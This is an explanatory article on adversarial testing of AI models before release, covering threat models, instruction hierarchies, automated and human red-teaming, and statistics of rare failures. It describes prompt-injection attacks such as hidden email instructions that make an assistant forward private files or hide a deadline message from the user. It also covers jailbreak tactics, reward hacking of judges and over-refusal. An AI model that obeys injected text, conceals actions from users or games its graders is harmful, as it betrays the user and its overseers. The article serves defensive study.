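# Adversarial testing of AI models before release, and how its results are used to build defences

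## How adversarial testing before release works

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking an AI model, with its developer's consent, to find failures before outsiders do. The attacker is a person or another model that writes inputs meant to cause harm. The defender is the model under attack, alone or together with its safeguards. When an attack works, the developer uses it to repair the defender, and the attacks start again.

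The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the use of these colours to the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose Cold War exercises cast the Soviet Union as red, and then to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has brought in outside testers for its most advanced models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

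### Why nobody can list the failures in advance

Testers cannot list every input to a language model the way they can list the machines on an office network, because any text is a possible input and any text may be an attack. Well-written ordinary software keeps commands separate from the data it handles, but a language model reads both as one run of text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every command with full privileges, including commands from strangers.

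Filtering out whatever looks like a command doesn't help much, because the same text can be information in one task and a request in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user has told an assistant to summarise the inbox, the question is information to report, but if the user has told it to answer the mail, the question becomes a request for project details, which the company may have forbidden the assistant to share.

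*SoK* (2026), a survey that sorts such attacks by technique, describes the range of possible attacks as unbounded. Cryptographers can prove some systems secure under stated conditions, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, so they have to search for failures through repeated rounds of testing.

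### Stating the threat model

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release an email assistant that can read a user's inbox, search the user's files and send mail. An outsider emails the user an ordinary-looking message containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's private files to the outsider's address. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant opens the message, follows the instruction and sends the files.

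This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. It is indirect because it arrives in an email, though it could also be in a web page or a file. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single input that works for many different forbidden requests. A user who jailbreaks a model is working against its developer, while the outsider in the example is working against the user.

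Before anyone writes an attack, the team states its threat model: what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can change and what resources he has. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) adds that the team should decide which artifact it is testing and what will count as success. For the email assistant, the attacker might want to get a private file sent to an outside address. He might control only the body of one email, but be able to make up to two hundred practice attempts on an account he opens himself.

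The tester has black-box access, meaning that he can send inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. A tester on the developer's staff may have white-box access, which is full knowledge of the model, including the numerical parameters set in training. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to measure the worst case, with grey-box attacks in between. The limit of two hundred tries is more contentious, because it is low by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). That paper gives attackers plenty of computing power, on the ground that a defence isn't secure in the way a good cipher is if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it.

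The threat model describes the attacker. The team also needs a rule for what the defender ought to do, and for conflicts between messages that rule is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of text by its source. Wallace and colleagues put the system message first, the user's message below it, and the output of tools such as a browser or an inbox last. OpenAI has since added a level for the developers who build applications on its models, so that the order now runs system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a calculation on sets. Begin with B₀, all possible responses, and take the sources in order of rank. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source *i* would accept, then

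Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

A lower-priority source can narrow the options that higher-priority sources leave open, but the model ignores it when it demands something they have ruled out. If the system message forbids sending files outside the company, the model ignores the hidden line telling it to send them.

But suppose the system message doesn't mention forwarding. The user has asked for a summary, and a response that summarises the mail and also forwards the files follows both the user's instruction and the thief's. A check for whether one response can follow every instruction therefore detects no conflict and lets the attack through. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, addresses this by giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some.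 Kariyappa and Suh instead count an action as a conflict when it goes beyond what the higher-ranking sources have authorised.

### Writing the attacks and judging them

The quickest way to attack the assistant is to paste a collection of old prompt injections into emails. These are static attacks, written before the defence existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the injection against the particular defence under test. A tester might start with a blunt order, see the assistant ignore it, and then present the forwarding as a routine step that the summary requires. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks commonly disguise the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's own.

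A model can do the same work. Guo and colleagues' automated attacker proposes a message, tries it on the current defender, receives the grade and sometimes the reply, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. Its weights stay fixed while the defender trains, but its attacks still get harder because the feedback comes from a defender that keeps improving.

Developers can also train the attacker itself, usually by reinforcement learning. The attacker model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the attacker and defender train against each other at the same time, the method is called self-play. OpenAI built its automated attacker GPT-Red in this way. Training that rewards success can lead an attacker to keep using one trick that works, which researchers call mode collapse. OpenAI has described automated attackers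 as prone either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work.

A program, a model or a person then judges whether each attack succeeded. For the email assistant, a few lines of code can check whether a private file went to an outside address. But code can't determine whether an answer about chemistry amounts to forbidden help. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks for this reason. They could have used a model as the judge, but that invites reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. Attackers also exploit weak judges, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

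The usual measure is the attack success rate, a term used for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the team sets up 40 scenarios, each with its own inbox, user request and target file, and makes ten attempts in each. If 24 of the 400 attempts succeed, spread across 12 scenarios, the attack success rate is 6% of attempts or 30% of scenarios. The 6% is the relevant figure for an outsider who can try only once, and the 30% for one who can keep trying.

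Counting failures doesn't explain why they happen. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, read the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and sorted failures by the first step that went wrong. The reasoning may miss a relevant instruction, find the instructions but rank them wrongly, or get everything right and still be followed by a bad answer. In one test, the system message contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for the system message rewritten as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the ban, but its answer still contained the secret code. More training on whose instructions take priority would probably not have prevented this failure, but checking the finished answer might have.

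### Repair

The developer of the email assistant has four kinds of repair to choose from, and can combine them.

Further training changes the model itself. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results, then trained the defending model to answer as it would have without them. For the email assistant, the developer would collect the 24 successful messages, generate many more like them, and train the model to produce the plain summary each time. Every product that uses the retrained model gets the benefit. Training makes the model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore one.

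A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Here it might scan incoming mail for hidden instructions or outgoing mail for private files. Kariyappa and Suh tested a similar method in which the original model runs again, either to look for conflicting instructions in the conversation or to review its own draft.

The developer can also limit what the surrounding system lets the model do. The *Model Spec* lists sending an email among the actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with them. A stricter design would let no file leave the company until the user approves it. This works even when the model follows the hidden line. But it makes the assistant less useful, and a user who approves thirty requests a day may stop reading them.

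Finally, the company can delay or restrict the release. It might hold the product back for a month, ship it without file forwarding, or offer it to a few customers at first. The model is still as easy to fool, but fewer people are exposed while the company makes the other repairs.

### Retesting, and the check for over-refusal

After the repair, the team reruns the old attacks to check whether the fix works and whether it has undone an earlier one. Success is weak evidence, because a model trained on 24 messages and their variants may have learned only to recognize their phrasing. So the team also runs a held-out test, using attacks, tasks or models that it kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data and found that resistance to them still rose by over 30%.

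The team also needs new adaptive attacks from someone who knows what the repair was. If emailing outside addresses now requires a click, the attacker will look for a way to get someone to click, or for a route out of the company other than email. Testing only with static attacks can make a repair look much better than it is. With Kariyappa and Suh's self-monitoring in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 broke the hierarchy 86% less often under static attacks, but only 45% less often under adaptive ones.

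Finally, the team checks the repaired assistant for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by giving it ordinary work such as forwarding an invoice to the accountant or answering a colleague who wants the agenda. An assistant that refuses to open any email is safe from attacks sent by email, but it is useless. Over-refusal can make a model look safer than it is, and training against attacks encourages it because refusing is an easy way to score well. Guo and colleagues included over-refusal cases in training, using harmless requests that an attacker had rewritten to look forbidden. After training, their model's score on this kind of task rose from 0.79 to 1.00. Its score on an outside test of over-refusal barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. The outside test is better evidence because the model had not trained on similar tasks. However, the repair reduced the share of chat comparisons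 that the model won against an older OpenAI model from 0.71 to 0.66.

The next round of testing then targets the repaired assistant. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is only for show unless each finding is recorded, ranked by risk and fixed, and the fix is verified to have caused no new problem.

### Two claims about repeated rounds

Many developers and researchers think repetition matters more than any single test. Their view contains two claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

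The first claim is that the strongest attacks come from repeated rounds of attack and defence. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that as the defenders grew more robust, the attacker could earn its reward only by finding stronger and more varied attacks. That is plausible, but OpenAI also trained this attacker with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which could also explain the attacks' strength. A fair test would compare its attacks with those of an attacker trained with the same computing power against a target that never changes.

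The second claim is that defences built without such rounds rely on outdated threat models, so they stop the attackers their designers had in mind but fail against the attackers they actually face. The best-known evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. NIST describes the same pattern in older work on image classifiers, where researchers published defences after testing them against weak attackers and stronger attacks later broke them. However, some of the 12 defences may have been unsound when published rather than outdated, because Nasr and colleagues used existing attack ideas and applied them with more care and computing power. A defence developed through many rounds of testing might also have failed against the same effort.

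## What game theory and statistics predict

The theoretical argument for both claims treats testing and repair as a game in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. The argument holds for the games that theorists define, but extending it to language models requires assumptions about how models learn and how attackers behave, some of which are doubtful.

### The worst attack the threat model allows

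Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of resisting such changes as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. The attacker adds to the image whichever change δ, from a set S of allowed changes, most increases the loss L, which measures how badly the classifier does. E is the average of this worst-case loss over all images, and the defender chooses the classifier's parameters θ to make that average as small as possible. For a language model, the defender minimises the expected harm of the worst attack the threat model allows.

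The set S is the threat model in mathematical form. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter each pixel by up to a small fixed amount. For the email assistant, S would contain every text that an outsider could put in the body of an email. If the defender gets the loss close to zero even when the attacker chooses the attack in S that maximizes it, then no attack in S works, including those nobody has invented yet, which is a much stronger guarantee than passing a test on known attacks.

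However, the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside S. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that training on one kind of pixel change gives only limited protection against changes measured in another way. The guarantee also requires the true maximum, which can't be computed in practice for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss. They restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that other attacks using the same kind of information wouldn't do much better, though they couldn't rule out a rare, much worse attack.

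If the formula's search for the strongest attack is weak, the resulting defence is weak too. Athalye and colleagues describe a classifier trained against a weak attack. Its accuracy was 80% under that attack and 30% under a stronger one. When a developer trains a language model this way, a human tester or an attacker model looks for the attacks instead, and there is less reason to think that the best one found is close to the strongest possible.

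The order of moves also matters. In the formula, the defender commits to a defence first, and the attacker then looks for the attack that works best against it. In this invented example, a developer chooses among three defences and outsiders have three attacks. The figures are the share of attack attempts that succeed.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Attack A3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence D1 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
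| Defence D2 | 50% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Defence D3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A developer who runs a static test with attack A1 will choose defence D1, which lets through only 5% of those attempts. Attackers who know they are facing D1 will switch to A2 and succeed 60% of the time. D3 is the best choice against attackers who can adapt, because none of the attacks succeeds against it more than 25% of the time. A test with a single fixed attack would not lead the developer to choose D3, since D1 performs best against A1 and A3, and D2 performs best against A2.

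If the attacker had to commit first, his best choice would be A3, which would get him 20%. If he chose A1 or A2, the developer would respond with D1 or D2 respectively and limit him to 5%. Moving second therefore gains him 5 percentage points against a developer who chose D3, and 40 against one who trusted the static test and chose D1.

This example illustrates the second claim, since D1 is a good defence against the attacker its designers had in mind. But a developer who had listed all three attacks at the start and compared each defence's worst case would have chosen D3 without any rounds. Rounds are useful when any text may be an attack, because nobody can then list every attack in advance.

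Even the worst-case column can understate the danger, because each figure is an average over many inputs. Suppose one attack breaks half of a model's inputs and another breaks the other half. Tested separately, each leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who uses the right one on each input leaves it with 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. This is also why Mądry and colleagues' formula takes the maximum for each input before averaging.

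D3 might have the same weakness. If A1, A2 and A3 all succeed on the same quarter of requests, 25% is the right figure for an attacker who can try all three. If each succeeds on a different quarter, that attacker will get through on 75% of requests. For D1 the combined figure could be anything from 60% to 85%, depending on the overlap, so D3 could be the worse defence. To find out, a developer has to record which requests each attack succeeded on.

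### Why repeated rounds should produce stronger attacks

The argument for the first claim is that an attacker model learns only where some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Repairing the defender removes the easy successes, so the next round rewards attacks that are harder to find, and training moves the attacker towards them.

The opening step follows from the way developers train attackers. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each forbidden request the attacker makes a group of attempts, and a judge scores each one from 0 to 1. The method then compares each score with the rest of its group:

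advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight attempts that each score 1 or 0, two successes give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

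If the attacker succeeds 50% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, only about 8% do. The most useful opponent is therefore one that the attacker beats some of the time. Partial credit makes mixed outcomes less necessary, because two failed attempts can then get different scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues also scored the attacker's prompts directly so that the attacker would learn something while successes were rare.

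The next step in the argument assumes that repair removes the easy successes, and this depends on how broadly the repair generalises. Training that teaches the defender to resist a whole family of attacks forces the attacker to find a different kind. But if the defender has learned to resist only the wording of past attacks, the attacker can succeed in the next round by paraphrasing them.

A frozen defender doesn't create this pressure. Once the attacker finds a trick that works every time, its groups contain only successes, and training no longer pushes it to find others. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks.

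All this makes the first claim plausible, but it proves only that repeated rounds keep supplying an opponent of suitable difficulty. Other methods might do the same. A developer could train the attacker against a series of frozen models, each harder than the last, or against one strong model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that training against a relatively strong frozen defender, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, produced attacks that worked better on models the attacker had not encountered. The target's difficulty may therefore matter more than whether it is learning.

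The rounds can also break down, because learning stops if one side always wins. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attacks contains a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start from scratch, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They solved this by training the attacker alone first. But the problem can return late in training, when successes become rare again. The developer then can't tell whether the defender has become robust or the attacker has stopped finding new attacks without testing the defender against a new attacker.

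The two sides can also cycle through the same strategies if the developer always repairs against the latest attack and the attacker always responds to the latest defence. In the table, the developer starts with D1, so the attacker uses A2. The developer then moves to D2, the attacker goes back to A1, and the developer returns to D1. This can repeat indefinitely without the developer reaching D3, which is never the best answer to any single attack. Each repair looks like progress because it cuts the current attack's success rate to 5%.

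The developer can break this cycle by keeping the old attacks. Against an equal mixture of A1 and A2, D1 lets through 32.5% of attempts, D2 27.5% and D3 25%, so the developer now picks D3. Breaking the cycle is a better reason than record-keeping to save every successful attack, although the collection grows with each round and training on it takes more compute.

Forgetting can also make an old attack work again, but for a different reason. A network stores its resistance to all attacks in the same parameters, so training on new attacks can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. An attacker can likewise forget an attack that stopped working and be unable to use it when the defender becomes vulnerable to it again.

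A result from Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, may reflect a mild form of this. They generated training examples with a running average of each model's recent versions. When they used only the latest version, the success rate of one fixed set of jailbreaks rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. They suggest the model may have overfitted to recent changes, but didn't test that explanation separately.

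The hardest problem to fix is that attackers specialise. An attacker is rewarded for beating one particular opponent, so its attacks can improve against that opponent without becoming more dangerous to any other model. Attackers are also prone to mode collapse, where they keep repeating the same tactic. If one trick works 60% of the time and another works 40%, an attacker scores highest by always using the first. In principle, a defender that is also learning should make repeating one trick less effective. Liu and colleagues' attacker spread its attacks over several tactics when the defender trained alongside it, and no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker narrowed to a few framings even though its defender was learning too, and attempts to keep its wording varied did little to widen its strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this left their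 defender weak against jailbreaks written in a different style. Theory alone can't explain why one attacker diversified and the other didn't, because the two teams used different training methods and rewards.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the rounds went on until neither side could do better by changing strategy alone, a state called a Nash equilibrium, the defender would reply safely to every possible prompt. In their game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a reply that is both safe and useful can score more. At equilibrium, the defender's replies all score at least 0.

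The proof is by contradiction. If one prompt still got an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attacker could hold the score to −1 by sending that prompt every time. His equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for him, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing everything, which means the players weren't at equilibrium. So at equilibrium, no prompt gets an unsafe reply.

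This describes the end of the game, and Liu and colleagues add that training isn't guaranteed to get there. The invented table also has an equilibrium, in which the developer plays D3 and the attacker plays an even mixture of A1 and A2, but a developer who always repairs against the latest attack never reaches it.

"Safe" here also means whatever the reward model scores as safe. If it scores a dangerous chemistry answer written as a poem as safe, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium. The proof assumes the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. For such models, the same reasoning only bounds the average score on each prompt, which can be good even if an occasional reply is unsafe.

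The largest difficulty is that the theorem doesn't rule out a defender that refuses everything. A refusal scores 0, so if there is even one request to which no reply scores higher, an attacker who always sends that request and a defender that refuses everything are at equilibrium, even though the defender is useless. Liu and colleagues discourage blanket refusal in their experiments by having the attacker disguise harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and by penalising the defender for refusing the harmless ones.

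In an appendix, they try to extend the theorem to these extra aims by treating them as constraints. One constraint is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they state that the guarantee still holds. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint forbids. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one, but that assumes the model can tell the two kinds of request apart under attack, which is most of the problem.

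Paulus and colleagues, working at Meta, object to the zero-sum game. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, the attacker can win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They argue that a defender trained this way won't become robust. They also object to Liu and colleagues' use of one model in both roles, arguing that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted will be unsafe as a defender.

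Their alternative keeps two separate models but changes the rewards. On a harmful request, the defender is rewarded for deflecting, which means offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker is rewarded for obtaining compliance. On a harmless request, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for provoking a deflection. The attacker no longer gains anything from gibberish and must instead make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which is closer to how real jailbreaks work and how over-refusal happens. A judge also checks that the rewritten request keeps the original meaning, so that the attacker can't win by changing the subject.

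Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one equilibrium when they penalise each model for drifting from its starting version and treat it as a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for every prompt. In such a table, the best reply to a prompt is the same no matter who sends it, so the ideal defender wouldn't depend on the attacker. But changing a real network's reply to one prompt can also change its replies to others, and the network trains on only a tiny sample of prompts. An attacker is therefore useful for finding prompts where the defender is weak.

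Because of the penalty for drifting, even a perfectly trained defender at this equilibrium retains a small chance of doing harm. Its probability of giving each reply is the starting probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. If a safe reply earns one unit more reward than a harmful one, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a harmful reply that started at even odds ends up at roughly 1 in 22,000.

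### How much a clean test proves

If each attempt had a 1 in 22,000 chance of success, a test of 3,000 attempts would find nothing 87% of the time. After such a test, a team needs to know which failure rates it can rule out.

Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding. The probability that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

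*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

If the true success rate were higher than 0.1%, the team would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes, so it can use 0.1% as its 95% upper confidence limit. When no attempt succeeds, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

The upper limit isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. But the test hasn't ruled out a rate of 0.1%, and at that rate a thousand attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one success. The same calculation for tests of other sizes gives these results:

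| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Each tenfold improvement requires ten times as many attempts. A thousand attempts is very few for a popular product. At the limit in the bottom row, a million attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success.

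Adaptive attackers increase the risk further, because their attempts aren't independent. An attacker who reads each refusal and revises his next message has a better chance on the five-hundredth try than on the first. If his chance starts at 0.1% and doubles after every hundred failures, he has a 96% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts, compared with 39% if it stays at 0.1%. Once he succeeds, he can reuse the jailbreak or publish it, so one success may become thousands. A developer can reduce an attacker's chances by banning accounts after repeated suspicious requests, but has to notice the attacker first.

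The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each paraphrased 100 ways, and all the paraphrases of an idea succeed or fail together. The team has then effectively run 30 tests rather than 3,000, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about 9.5% on the chance that a new idea will work. This is a good reason to report the number of distinct strategies tested as well as the number of attempts.

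Testers can learn more from failed attempts by measuring how close each one came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a jailbreak which fails once may succeed if someone sends it again. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the harmful behaviour. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

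1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

With a thousand prompts at 0.1% each, the result is again 63%. But real prompts have very different elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk usually comes from the few worst ones, which a small test probably doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, try to predict those from the worst prompts in the test. They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities, convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. The points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to make a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

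To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Anthropic models from 2024, they took samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Across these settings, the forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They reported 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give a developer false confidence. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

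For most of these forecasts, the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of its tries.

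The same forecasts can help a team decide which attacker to use its computing budget on. They were right 63% of the time about whether many prompts from a model that needs little compute would work better than fewer from one that needs more. Always choosing whichever option was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

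These results help a developer predict what a large number of similar prompts will do, but they don't cover the threat that most worries developers. The simulated attackers didn't adapt, and the larger set of prompts came from the same source as the smaller one and was at most a thousand times as large. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, and that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model.

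The alternative is to search for failures directly, as an automated attacker does. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Finding very rare failures is less of a drawback when the threat is a determined attacker, because he is searching too and needs only one prompt that works.

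## Human testers: expert exercises and public competitions

Developers relied on people to search for failures before they had models that could do it, and they still pay for human testing. People work slowly, but they can notice kinds of harm that nobody asked them to look for. How much a developer learns from them depends on whom it recruits, what it lets them see, how long they have, what it pays them for and who decides whether an attack worked.

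### Paying by the conversation

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic in enough detail for others to repeat it. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chatted with an assistant and tried to make it say harmful things, without knowing which of 12 models they were talking to. The instructions suggested some topics but otherwise let the workers use their own ideas. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations.

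After every message the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a scoring model, which it used to build two defences. In one, the assistant wrote 16 replies and showed only those that scored as least harmful. In the other, reinforcement learning trained the assistant to write replies that scored well. The workers also tested these defences by attacking the models that used them.

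Choosing among 16 replies gave the most protection, though Ganguli and colleagues suspected this was because those models tended to give evasive answers. A simpler defence was to give the model examples of good behaviour to imitate. This had made a model less toxic in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, but it made no clear difference against human attackers. It is a small, early case of a defence that did well on a static test but poorly against people who could adapt.

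Each worker rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and by this measure about 35% succeeded. But people often disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49. Some replies also needed expertise to judge, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether workers who asked for bomb-making instructions could recognise correct ones.

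Workers were paid by the set, which rewarded speed, so some reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for malicious code among the workers' 38,961 attacks, although the models had some ability to write it. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got a model to produce offensive material by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that was missing from the workers' data.

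### Competing for prizes

Later exercises often replaced piece rates with prizes. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams built defences to protect a secret and then tried to extract other teams' secrets. The contest produced more than 137,000 conversations, but teams didn't repair their defences after the attacks, so it can't show what further rounds would have added.

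Two larger contests took place on the Arena, a website owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh. A participant chooses a scenario and an anonymous model, writes an attack and sees the response at once. Gray Swan's general rules in 2025 banned bots and scripts, and participants couldn't share jailbreaks until the company had awarded the prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants attacked agents, models that act through tools such as a database or a shopping account. In one of the 44 scenarios, a medical assistant could look up the records of 100 patients but was told to discuss only the current user's, and participants had to obtain someone else's. An automated judge ruled on each attack, and experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could hear appeals. Attacks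 succeeded against all 22 models in every scenario.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with a harder task. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action and a model judged whether the final reply revealed the attack.

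| | Crowdworkers, 2022 | Agents, spring 2025 | Indirect injection, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 324 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 12 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 38,961 conversations | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 35%, by the workers' own ratings | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 35% | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |
| Payment | by the set or the hour | $171,800 in prizes | $40,000 in prizes |

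Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7%. This is much higher than the 3.4% in the table because they divide by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. By their measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

In the later contest, the success rate per attempt varied widely between models, from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

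Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance, knew which action they had to trigger, and faced models without the usual filters. Real attackers rarely have those advantages, but they may have more time. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so the participants hadn't run out of attacks when it ended. OpenAI has since compared GPT-Red with these competitors.

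Prize rules affect what participants look for. In the spring 2025 contest, according to Gray Swan's *agent red teaming*, half of the prize money went to the people who broke the most scenarios. Only a participant's first success against each model in each scenario counted, and speed decided ties. The best plan was therefore to find one working attack and reuse it everywhere. Participants found such attacks. A single template, with only the harmful request changed, broke 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues ran a human contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which favours short attacks over reliable ones. Anthropic's bug bounties have paid for universal jailbreaks, which directs testers towards those.

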